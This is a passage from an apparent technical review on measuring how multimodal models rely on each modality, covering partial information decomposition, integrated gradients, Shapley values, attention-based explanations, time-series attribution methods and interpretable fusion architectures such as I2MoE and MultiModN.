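Another approach divides the information that voice and face carry about a target instead of dividing a model's score. Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces our uncertainty about another on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Partial information decomposition splits the total into redundant information R, unique information for each modality (U₁ for voice and U₂ for face) and synergistic information S:

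information from voice = R + U₁

information from face = R + U₂

information from both = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

We can calculate the left-hand sides from the data, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the parts. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, adopt a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers every imaginary dataset in which voice has the same relation to the target as in the real data, and so does face, but voice and face may be related to each other in any way. Synergy is then

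S = information from both in the real data − smallest information from both in any of these datasets

The unique information of the voice is the smallest amount that it adds to the face in any of these datasets. The rest of the voice's information about the target is redundant. These definitions assume that redundant and unique information should depend only on how each modality relates to the target, while synergy can also depend on how the modalities occur together.

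In the COPY example, voice and face always match, the target is the same as both, and calm and angry are equally likely. Each modality gives 1 bit about the target and both together still give 1 bit, so all of the information is redundant. In the XOR example, voice and face are independent, each is angry half the time, and the target is "yes" if they differ. Neither alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so there is 1 bit of synergy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls XOR the canonical example of synergistic information.

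In AND, voice and face are again independent and each is angry half the time, but the target is "yes" only if both are angry. The probability of "yes" is 25 percent, so the uncertainty about the target is 0.811 bits. If the voice is calm, the target is "no", and if it is angry, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so knowing the voice reduces the uncertainty to 0.5 bits on average. Each modality alone therefore gives 0.311 bits, and both together give all 0.811.

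To split the 0.811 bits that voice and face together give about the answer, imagine a second dataset in which they always match. In 25 percent of calls both are angry and the answer is "yes", in 25 percent both are angry and the answer is "no", and in 50 percent both are calm and the answer is "no". Each modality has the same relation to the answer as before, but neither adds information to the other, so the unique information is zero. Together they give only 0.311 bits in this dataset, so the synergy in the original dataset is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

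| Target | Redundant | Unique to voice | Unique to face | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

OR, where the target is "yes" if at least one modality is angry, has exactly the same information values as AND. This is because OR is AND with calm and angry swapped and "yes" and "no" swapped, and renaming the labels doesn't change the information. AND and OR are the rules behind BOTH and EITHER, so this method again fails to distinguish the two classifiers, although the sign of the interaction term did distinguish them.

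### Information in real datasets

Real pictures and recordings have too many possible values for an exact calculation, so Liang and colleagues developed two ways to estimate the four parts. One groups the inputs into clusters and solves the problem exactly for those, and the other trains neural networks to approximate the answer. The table shows some of their estimates, in bits. Where the two modalities differ in unique information, the first modality is the one with more.

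| Dataset | Task | Redundant | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Questions about photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 |
| CLEVR | Questions about images | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| MOSEI | Sentiment | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AV-MNIST | Written and spoken digits | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

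The pattern is plausible, including the high synergy for sarcasm and for questions about pictures. Liang and colleagues also asked three people to rate 50 examples from each of six datasets. In four of the six, the part the raters judged largest was also the largest in the estimates.

The amounts are much less reliable than the pattern. In one artificial dataset with 0.56 bits of synergy and no redundancy, the two methods estimated 0.14 and 0.15 bits of synergy, and 0.07 and 0.11 bits of redundancy. In another, with 0.58 bits of pure redundancy, they estimated 0.16 and 0.29 bits of redundancy.

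### Information is not use

These estimates describe datasets, but the body mass index example showed that a model need not use all the information in its dataset. To study models, Liang and colleagues replace the true answers with a model's predictions and decompose the information again. Across ten kinds of model, they found an average of 0.41 bits of redundant, 0.37 bits of unique and 0.21 bits of synergistic information, and concluded that synergy is the hardest to learn. This method still measures only an association between inputs and predictions. For example, on matching calls, the predictions of VOICE-ONLY would contain 1 bit of redundant information, as if it used both modalities.

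The decomposition predicted how much performance falls when a modality is missing. The more unique information a modality had about a model's predictions, the more performance fell without it (correlation 0.8). Among modalities with almost no unique information, the fall was larger when there was more synergy (0.73) but was uncorrelated with redundancy (0.01). The redundancy result fits the earlier ablation of EITHER, which lost nothing when only one of two angry signs was removed.

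Studies of glioma show how far the two kinds of measurement can differ. In 479 patients with lower-grade tumours, Liang and colleagues estimated that genetic data had 0.06 bits of unique information about survival and that the other parts, including any information from the tissue images, were close to zero. Yet Swift and colleagues attributed about 38 percent of their networks' effects in lower-grade tumours to the images. The two studies processed the data differently, so better image features may explain part of the gap. Both estimates could still be right, because a network can rely heavily on images that contain little information about survival.

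### A score for vision-language models

Amit and colleagues applied the same definitions to the internal values of models that answer questions about pictures. They grouped the values for text, image and output into clusters, estimated the four parts, and calculated each modality's contribution from the unique information alone:

text share = unique information of text ÷ (unique information of text + unique information of image)

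Four models had text shares between 54 and 61 percent on questions from the VQA benchmark. Amit and colleagues interpret this as a fairly balanced use of text and image.

However, the share is 0/0 for COPY, XOR and AND, because none of them has any unique information. Amit and colleagues write that AND has some, since one calm input determines the answer, but under their own definition that information is redundant. The same problem arises whenever two modalities have the same relation to the target, because we can then imagine a dataset in which they always match, so the unique information of each is zero.

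This casts doubt on how they validated the score. They generated two independent random inputs with the same distribution and used their sum or product as the output. The score gave each input about 50 percent, which they took as confirmation. But both inputs have the same relation to the output, so the exact share is again 0/0. The 50 percent must come from small errors in two estimates that should both be zero. If a real model's true unique information is close to zero, similar errors would also produce a share near 50 percent, so the shares for real models mean little without the amounts of unique information used to compute them.

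It is also hard to explain why adding noise to the pictures raised the image's share from 42.6 to 44.9 percent. In a May 2026 version covering six models and six benchmarks, Amit and colleagues report a persistent imbalance between the modalities and attribute it to low synergy. The share doesn't include synergy, so readers need to see all four parts to judge this explanation.

### Rival definitions

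All of these numbers depend on how we define redundant information. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches since Williams and Beer introduced the framework in 2010, and find no consensus on which is best.

The dispute began with a simple case in which voice and face are independent and the target is the pair of them, so it has four possible values. Each modality gives 1 bit, and together they give 2. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) treats this as an example of unique information, with 1 bit for each modality, and the definition that Liang and colleagues use gives the same result. But the original measure by Williams and Beer gives 1 bit of redundancy, which also implies 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. It counts two modalities as redundant if they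 give the same amount of information, even if that information is about different things.

A better definition may not settle the matter, because some of the desired properties are incompatible. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three of them cannot all hold. Each extends a basic property of ordinary information, and one requires that no part be negative. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) also shows that with three modalities, the synergistic parts can add up to more than the total.

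Even with an agreed definition, the parts would describe a whole dataset rather than each example. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes an estimate for single examples, but describes measuring the parts at that level as an open problem. In the AND example, 0.311 and 0.5 bits are averages over very different calls. If voice and face are both calm, either one is enough to determine the answer, but if both are angry, both are needed.

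## Which features and which moments in time mattered?

A supervisor who knows that a model relied on a customer's face may still want to know whether it responded to a frown, a shadow or one second of a ten-minute call. Answering this requires a score for each feature, such as one pixel, one word or the loudness of the voice at one moment. A call has far more features than modalities, so the amount of computation a method needs matters more than it does when scoring modalities. The most common methods use gradients, occlusion or attention weights.

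### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient of a model's score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when we change only that feature slightly. A saliency map shows the size of this rate for every feature:

saliency of feature i = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Here F is the score and xᵢ is the value of the feature. Gradients require scores for inputs between 0 and 1, so we use the versions of the toy classifiers built from ReLU units. On the input (1,1), BOTH has a gradient of 4 for voice and 4 for face, and VOICE-ONLY has a gradient of 4 for voice and 0 for face. EITHER has a gradient of 0 for voice and 0 for face, because its score stops rising once voice and face add up to 1.

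Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that if changing a single feature from its reference value changes the prediction, that feature must get some credit. Gradients can give it none, which they regard as a basic failure. Gradients also depend on units, which is a drawback for multimodal models. If we record loudness in tenths of a decibel instead of decibels, its gradient becomes ten times smaller although the predictions stay the same, so comparing the gradient of a pixel with that of a sound makes little sense.

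Their method, integrated gradients, solves both problems. It moves from a reference input r to the actual input x in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

credit of feature i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

With a calm voice and face as the reference, the gradient of EITHER is 4 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 2, so voice and face get 2 points each. In BOTH, the gradient is 0 and then 4, which also gives 2 points each. In VOICE-ONLY, voice gets 4 points and face gets 0. These credits equal the Shapley values and again fail to distinguish EITHER from BOTH. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(r), so we can sum them, with their signs, over all the features of a modality.

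Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the reference is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 for the voice and 3 for the face. The voice is the smaller input all along the straight line from the reference to the actual values, so integrated gradients give it all the credit for the score of 1. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective. Their method, integrated gradients, takes much less computation, needing 20 to 300 gradient computations regardless of the number of features.

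Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records how much the score changes. It is ablation applied to features, so on (1,1) the change is 0 for each feature in EITHER and 4 for each feature in BOTH. It needs no access to the network's internals, but it takes one run per feature and misses features that can substitute for each other.

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights are even easier to obtain, because the model has already computed them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether these weights explain predictions, mainly in recurrent networks that read a text and then take an attention-weighted sum of their states across the words.

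Jain and Wallace tested the premise that words with large attention weights also matter by other measures. They compared rankings of the words using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets in the recurrent networks, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in simple networks that process each word separately. This contrast supports the warning by Madsen and colleagues about states that already mix information from several words.

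Jain and Wallace argue that different attention weights should produce a different prediction, because otherwise both sets of weights are equally plausible explanations. In one negative film review, the network's attention fell mainly on "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when they moved the attention to "was". For many texts, they could find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was the records of patients whom the network had correctly identified as diabetic, probably because a few words in those records determined the prediction.

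Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's evidence on agreement but reject their argument from alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with trained components, but Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one. On some tasks, attention is unnecessary. When they forced a network to weight all words in news articles equally, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

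They then trained networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, although the new weights were less extreme than those inserted by hand. To test the new weights, they used them in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights.

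This shows that the original weights pick out words that are informative about the target, which is one sense of reliance. It doesn't establish that the original network used those words. The imitators are better evidence on that question, because they made nearly the same predictions with attention that was a poor guide to the useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves caution researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a similar conclusion by changing the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Attention was only a noisy predictor of a word's importance, and rankings that used gradients often did better.

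### Why attention can't be added up by modality

The total attention on all image tokens is an ambiguous measure of the image's share, as *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the last two layers of VideoLLaMA3-7B, video tokens received 50.9 percent of the attention, which looks balanced, but the average text token received 157 times as much attention as the average video token. The two figures are consistent because there were roughly 160 video tokens for every text token.

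Both figures depend on more than the content. When Wu and colleagues fed a model ten copies of the same sound tokens, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per sound token rose from 1.16 to 8.70. They attribute the rise to attention spreading more thinly over redundant tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation. Attention weights at each step add up to 1, so extra copies with unchanged scores would reduce the weights of text and sound by the same factor. The model must also have scored the tokens differently, perhaps because of their new positions.

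They also sorted questions by this ratio for a model that answers questions about images. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 30 to 10 percent on the questions where attention favoured text most, and raised it from 15 to 20 percent on those where attention favoured text least. So the model depended on the image most for the questions where it seemed to attend to it least. However, the accuracies are all multiples of 5 percent, so each group may have contained a few dozen questions at most.

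A token can receive a large attention weight and still have little effect, because it adds to the sum its weight multiplied by a vector computed from the token. A weight of 0.4 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues found that some image tokens, mostly in the background, receive large weights whatever the text is about. Blocking these "visual attention sinks" hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. In one example in *VisiPruner* (2025), such tokens held 5.3 percent of the attention. When they were removed, nearly all of that attention moved to similarly uninformative text tokens, so the image's share of attention fell although little useful information had moved.

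Researchers have used various corrections. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), a study of clinical models, sets the weight of the first token in the sequence to zero. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) discards attention to text and compares only sound and video. These corrections make the numbers easier to compare within a study but harder to compare between studies.

No such correction can account for image information that reaches the answer through text positions. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, follow these indirect routes. They first estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later one and put the results in a matrix W. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, W³ gives those that pass through two, and so on:

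total contribution = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

The number γ sets how much weight longer routes receive. In one example, the evidence for an answer was a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contributions, 51st by the single strongest route, and 2nd by all routes together.

To compare image and text, however, Yuan and colleagues mask each modality as a whole instead of relying on these totals. They then calculate two-player Shapley values and rescale the image scores to match. In effect, they use attention to rank the patches within the image and ablation to measure how much the image matters.

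### What time adds

Before we can compare moments across modalities, we have to match them, which Joshi and colleagues call alignment. The streams may run at different rates, as in Whisper-Flamingo. If the sound also lags by a fifth of a second in a 25-frame-per-second video, the matching lip movement is five frames earlier than the timestamps suggest. Hospital records are even harder to align because blood tests and drug doses occur at irregular times. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that several standard explanation methods assume dense, regular measurements and need adapting to such records.

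In a model with memory, a signal can also affect the prediction some time after it enters. Suppose such a model predicts anger only if a customer shouts and later frowns. The customer shouts in second 2 and frowns in second 6. The anger score stays at 0 until second 6 and then jumps to 4, so a plot of the score over time suggests that only the frown mattered. Attention could be equally misleading, because the state at second 6 already contains the memory of the shout. Removing the shout from the recording would show that it was necessary.

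Neighbouring video frames raise a different problem, because they are nearly identical. Take a clip of five frames, of which the middle three show a frown. A model calculates

score = 4 × min(1, number of frowning frames) − 2

and predicts anger if the score is positive. The score for this clip is 2. If we replace any one frowning frame with a calm one, it stays at 2, and the same happens if we replace any two. If we replace all three, it falls to −2 and the prediction changes to calm. The table shows how many points several methods give the frowning frames.

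| Method | Each frowning frame | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one frame at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | 1.33 | 4 |
| Occlusion of all three together | not defined | 4 |

Occlusion gives the right total only if we choose a long enough window. Integrated gradients and Shapley values find the total without a window, but they divide it among the frames. At 25 frames per second, a three-second frown worth 4 points is spread over 75 frames, so each gets about 0.05 points. A word worth 1 point would rank above every frame, even though the whole frown mattered four times as much.

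### Methods made for time series

Researchers developed several methods for such data between 2020 and 2024. Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, learns a mask that hides as much of the input as possible without changing the prediction. As *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) explains, it also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring time steps. In outline, it minimises

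change in prediction + a × amount of input kept + b × differences between neighbouring mask values

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. Without the last term, the best mask for our clip would keep one arbitrary frowning frame and hide the other two. Dynamask typically replaces hidden values with a moving average, which keeps the input realistic but can preserve the evidence. The average of three frowning frames is still a frown.

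FIT (2020) measures how far the predicted probabilities shift when a generator fills in a missing observation. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, as does the credibility score for probabilistic circuits. WinIT (2023) adds up such shifts over a window of later predictions, so it can detect delayed effects like that of the shout. TimeSHAP (2021) calculates Shapley values for events as well as features.

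These specialised methods don't necessarily beat a general one. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares older methods on two artificial datasets and on electrocardiograms (ECGs). The table shows how well each method identified the time steps known to contain the signal, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Artificial shapes | Artificial sequences | ECG |
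|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.418 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.305 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.328 |

Integrated gradients did best on all three, although the method was not designed for time series. But a method scores well on this kind of test by finding where the information is, and a network might have used only part of that information.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) avoids that problem by using models with known formulas. Translated to the call-centre example, each model forecasts from the loudness of the voice in seconds 1 and 2, and loudness in second 2 depends on loudness in second 1. Model A uses only second 2, and model B uses both. Model C uses second 2 plus a multiple of the gap between the actual loudness in second 2 and the value expected from second 1. This gap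 is always zero in model C's data. The table shows how much credit each method gave to second 1.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ShapTime, another method that uses Shapley values, is clearly wrong about model A, which doesn't use second 1. FIT and WinIT are wrong about model B, and Dynamask barely detects its use of second 1. The paper also counts giving second 1 any credit in model C as an error, because on real data model C always gives the same forecast as model A. Whether this is an error depends on the earlier dispute over explaining the model or the data. Editing the loudness in second 1 would change model C's forecast, so TimeSHAP and integrated gradients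 are right that the model relies on second 1 in that sense.

Since 2025, researchers have changed which parts of the input they score and how they test those scores. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks* hides particular frequencies at particular times rather than whole time steps, which suits signals such as sound. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-ranked time steps and retrains the model on them, because the evidence is often spread over many steps. The study of clinical records adds up the scores of all the numbers that encode an event, so each blood test gets one signed score. None of these tests compares modalities as different as voice and face.

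### Sound and lips over time

*Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for two modalities. It examined six speech recognisers. AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo each have a decoder that reads the encoded signals through attention. Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP and Omni-AVSR reduce both sound and video to 12.5 tokens per second, then pass the tokens to a language model. For every word or part of a word in the transcript, the study estimated a Shapley value for each sound and video feature from 2,000 sampled combinations of features, then combined these values in three ways.

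*Global SHAP* is each modality's share of the total absolute SHAP values, as in MM-SHAP. By this measure, every system except Auto-AVSR relied more on the lips in noise. On TED talks, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share was still 66 percent at 0 decibels, so most of its shift came in heavier noise, while AV-HuBERT shifted more gradually. The table shows the percentage audio share on BBC programmes with background chatter.

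| Noise level | Llama-AVSR | Omni-AVSR | Auto-AVSR | Whisper-Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.4 | 59.9 | 56.5 | 94.7 |
| 10 dB | 64.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 94.5 |
| 5 dB | 63.3 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 94.2 |
| 0 dB | 62.2 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 93.1 |
| −5 dB | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 90.2 |
| −10 dB | 46.0 | 42.7 | 55.3 | 88.3 |

The type of noise matters as well as its level. At −10 decibels, music and environmental sounds shifted the shares less than chatter did, and they caused word error rates of 2.6 to 7.8 percent, compared with 26.3 to 40.9 percent for chatter. At a given noise level, the shares were about the same for well-transcribed and badly transcribed recordings. Omni-AVSR's audio share at −10 decibels was 45 to 46 percent in both cases, so this measure can't be used to detect a bad transcript.

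*Generative SHAP* calculates the same share separately for each fifth of the transcript. In the 20 longest clean recordings, the audio share rose from beginning to end, from 65 to 71 percent in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63 to 72 percent in Omni-AVSR. In noise, both systems' audio shares fell and then rose. AV-HuBERT's share varied by less than 3 points. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that earlier words help the systems interpret noisy sound later. The method can't test this, because it always leaves the earlier words in place and assigns them no share. The audio share could rise even if sound and video both mattered less and the predictions relied mostly on the earlier words.

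*Temporal Alignment SHAP* asks whether early features affect early words and late features affect late words. For a group of features k and a section w of the transcript, it is

alignment = sum of |credit| of k for w ÷ sum of |credit| of k for the whole transcript

In AV-HuBERT, each part of the sound and the video mainly affected the corresponding part of the transcript. This pattern weakened but persisted at −10 decibels. The formula divides each group's credit by its own total, so a clear pattern for video shows when the video had an effect, but not how large it was. The times are also approximate. In the systems with language models, the study masks features after the encoders have processed them, so a feature may already contain information from other moments.

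### Shapley shares and stream weights

Stream weights, used in older audio-visual recognisers, are much easier to obtain than these shares because the recogniser already computes one per modality at each moment. But they measure a different quantity. In the earlier example of "do" and "to", the lips had the larger stream weight but fitted both words equally well. If we take the difference between the two words' scores as the payoff and treat an absent stream as neutral, the Shapley value is 0.139 for sound and 0 for the lips, so sound gets all the credit. The Shapley value therefore matches the stream weight multiplied by the weight of evidence, which we can calculate directly from the model without sampling.

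Fixed weights don't imply fixed contributions. In a multi-stream model with fixed stream weights, sound contributes less to the choice between two words when noise makes them equally likely based on the audio. This distinction also casts doubt on an explanation in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, where Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute Auto-AVSR's nearly constant audio share to fusion layers whose weights don't adapt to noise.

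For a whole sentence, the products keep their signs, unlike the shares in *Dr. SHAP-AV*. An engineer can also reduce a stream weight when a microphone fails and calculate the effect on each score. A Shapley share can't be adjusted this way, but it can describe a network without stream weights, including the effects of layers that mix sound and lip movements.

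## Can a neural network be built so that its use of each modality is visible?

Designers can build a network whose intermediate numbers show what each modality contributed, instead of explaining a finished network from the outside. The best-known argument for this approach is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 case for using interpretable models, rather than explanations of black boxes, in high-stakes decisions such as those in medicine and criminal justice. An explanation that always agreed with a black box would be equivalent to it and make it unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people relying on it may not know which.

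Rudin also argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Her claim is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. But multimodal models often start from pixels and sound waves, which mean little individually. Many designers therefore keep a neural encoder for each modality and make only the fusion step readable, as in the probabilistic circuits described earlier.

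### One score per modality

An additive network processes each modality separately and adds up the results:

score = voice score + face score + constant

Suppose a customer's voice score is 1.8, the face score is −0.4 and the constant is −1, for a total of 0.4. Replacing the face with one that scores 0.5 would raise the total by 0.9, whatever the voice score. Ablation and Shapley values agree on such a network if they use the same reference input. Only the zero point of each score is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every voice score and subtracting 1 from every face score changes no prediction. A face score of −0.4 is therefore meaningful only relative to a reference, such as the average customer.

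Like naive Bayes, an additive network can reproduce VOICE-ONLY but not the scores of EITHER or BOTH. Hessel and Lee's EMAP results suggest that this restriction has little effect on accuracy on some tasks but lowers it a lot on others.

*Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple additive baseline that averaged the predictions of nine separately trained models, three each for text, sound and images. The baseline recognised humour with 62.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.7 percent for a network that joined the features of all nine models. The best of the nine scored 69.3 percent alone, so part of the loss came from giving good and bad models equal weight rather than from the additive form.

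### Weights for single and combined modalities

A network can keep the sum but add terms for combinations. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Routing*, compute seven features from text, sound and video: one for each modality, one for each pair and one for all three. Each feature has an activation between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly it counts overall, and a routing weight for each label, such as "happy" or "sad". The score of a label is

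score = sum over features of (activation × routing weight × the feature's own score for that label)

To find the routing weights, the network first builds a summary of each label from all the features, weighted equally. It then compares each feature with each summary, shifts the feature's weight towards the labels it matches best, and rebuilds the summaries. It does this twice for every input.

The table shows accuracy in percent for sentiment on a seven-point scale (CMU-MOSEI) and for four emotions (IEMOCAP). MulT is an ordinary fusion transformer, and the routing network uses the same design to compute its features. The plain sum adds up the seven features without routing.

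| Task | Plain sum | Multimodal Routing | MulT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 48.6 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| Happy | 87.0 | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| Sad | 83.2 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Angry | 85.2 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
| Neutral | 67.4 | 70.4 | 72.4 |

Routing scored at most 3.4 points below MulT. The plain sum did worse even though it includes features for pairs and triples of modalities, so its lower accuracy can't be due to a lack of interactions.

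The contributions in the formula are exact, but Tsai and colleagues mostly interpret the activation and the routing weight without the third factor, the feature's score for the label. This repeats the mistake of reading stream weights as contributions, because a feature with a large weight adds little if its score is close to zero. A feature's routing weights also add up to 1 over the labels, so a high weight shows which label the feature matches best, not whether it matters more than other features.

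This affects one of Tsai and colleagues' main conclusions, that the model relies on sound to predict extremely negative sentiment. They base it on the sound feature's average routing weight for "highly negative", which was between 0.53 and 0.75, far above the 0.14 expected if the weight were spread evenly over the seven labels. But the average covers clips of every sentiment, and without the third factor we can't tell whether the sound raised or lowered the score for "highly negative".

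The features for pairs of modalities are also hard to interpret. In one clip, a speaker frowns while advising people who dislike musicals to avoid a film, but gives no opinion of it. The network correctly predicted neutral sentiment and gave the text-video feature a high weight, which Tsai and colleagues take as a sign that the network needed both modalities. But the design allows a feature computed from text and video to use only the text.

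They still separate more than Graph-MFN, a 2018 network that combines modalities in a fusion graph. According to Tsai and colleagues, Graph-MFN did not separate the contributions of single modalities from those of combinations.

### Experts for different kinds of information

More recent networks divide the work by kind of information. The review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) reports that a single fusion model detected sarcasm with an F1 score of about 89 percent when the modalities were redundant, but only about 24 percent when the sarcasm was synergistic. This observation motivated MMOE, an early version of these networks.

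*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) trains several small fusion networks, called experts. There is one expert for the unique information in each modality, one for redundant information and one for synergistic information. Another network takes all the modalities as input and gives each expert a weight for that case. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' predictions.

All experts receive all modalities. To make them specialise, training replaces one modality at a time with random numbers and rewards each expert for a different response. The voice expert's output should change when the voice is replaced but not when the face is. The redundancy expert's output should stay the same in both cases, and the synergy expert's output should change in both.

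With MulT as the fusion method, the experts raised accuracy from 59.6 to 65.1 percent in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and from 68.8 to 71.9 percent in predicting sentiment. Without the interaction training, accuracy in diagnosing Alzheimer's was only 58.7 percent. The experts lowered accuracy from 72.4 to 69.8 percent in predicting deaths among hospital patients, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between the classes. An older fusion method without experts predicted sentiment more accurately than MulT with them, at 76.6 percent.

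Training does not guarantee that each expert handles only the kind of information it is named for. An expert that adds 2 points for an angry voice and 2 for an angry face meets the requirement for synergy, because its output changes when either is missing, even though the two do not interact. An expert that always gives the same output meets the requirement for redundancy. On the sentiment task, one expert alone came within 0.6 points of the whole network, which suggests that it handled much more than one kind of information.

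PathMoE is an extension for classifying children's brain tumours. Neuropathologists examined the interactions it weighted most heavily in corrected diagnoses and found these explanations clinically plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) searches for important pairs of words and image patches within I2MoE's experts. It computes importance scores from the trained experts, so its explanations are again post hoc.

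### Adding one modality at a time

*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that processes modalities one at a time. The network starts with a state, a vector of numbers that contains no information about the current case. An encoder for the first modality updates the state, the encoder for the second updates it again, and so on. After each step, a decoder turns the state into a prediction, so a doctor could see how the estimate changes after the X-ray and again after the written notes. If a modality is missing, the network skips its encoder.

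Swamy and colleagues report that their network performed no worse than one that joined the same features all at once, across ten tasks in medicine, education and weather forecasting. Both networks used simple layers on features extracted in advance, so the result may not extend to networks that mix raw inputs earlier. The researchers also compared their network with a transformer, but the transformer did no better than chance on the two medical tasks.

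Skipping a missing modality clearly helps when the absence of a test is informative. Swamy and colleagues trained both networks on hospital data in which one modality was missing for 80 percent of one class of patients, then tested them with the pattern reversed. The ordinary network's AUROC fell to 0.385 (guessing scores 0.5) because it had learned to treat the absence as a sign of the diagnosis. MultiModN's score fell by only about 10 percent.

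The prediction after each step is exact, but the change credited to a modality depends on the steps before it. Suppose voice and face are independent, and each is angry half the time. A network has learned to estimate the probability that a classifier will score 4. The table shows its estimates, in percent, for an angry voice and an angry face, and the resulting credits in percentage points.

| Classifier | No input | After voice | After both | Credit, voice first | Credit, face first |
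|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 75 | 100 | 100 | voice 25, face 0 | voice 0, face 25 |
| BOTH | 25 | 50 | 100 | voice 25, face 50 | voice 50, face 25 |
| VOICE-ONLY | 50 | 100 | 100 | voice 50, face 0 | voice 50, face 0 |

When the voice comes first, the face gets no credit in EITHER or VOICE-ONLY, although only VOICE-ONLY ignores the face. In BOTH, whichever modality comes last gets twice as much credit as the other. Averaging each modality's credit over the two orders gives its Shapley value.

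MultiModN processes modalities in a fixed order unless training randomises it. Even with a fixed order, it can skip modalities, so 16 combinations would be enough to calculate Shapley values for four modalities. Swamy and colleagues instead measure a modality's importance by running its encoder alone. The 921 patients in their experiment had all four modalities, so with a fixed order the later encoders would never have been trained to start from an empty state.

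### Training with missing modalities

Bai and colleagues address this lack of practice directly. Lluna combines the features of nine frozen models, and training removes one modality at a time, for example from text, sound and video to text and sound, and then to text alone. Removing a modality therefore doesn't give the network an unfamiliar input, which was a major objection to ablating ordinary networks. Its prediction is

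prediction = direct prediction + learned scale × correction from the combined features

The first term, which Bai and colleagues call "private", can mix modalities too, because a single network computes it from the features of all available modalities. So although the formula looks like a sum of separate effects and an interaction, its terms don't separate the two.

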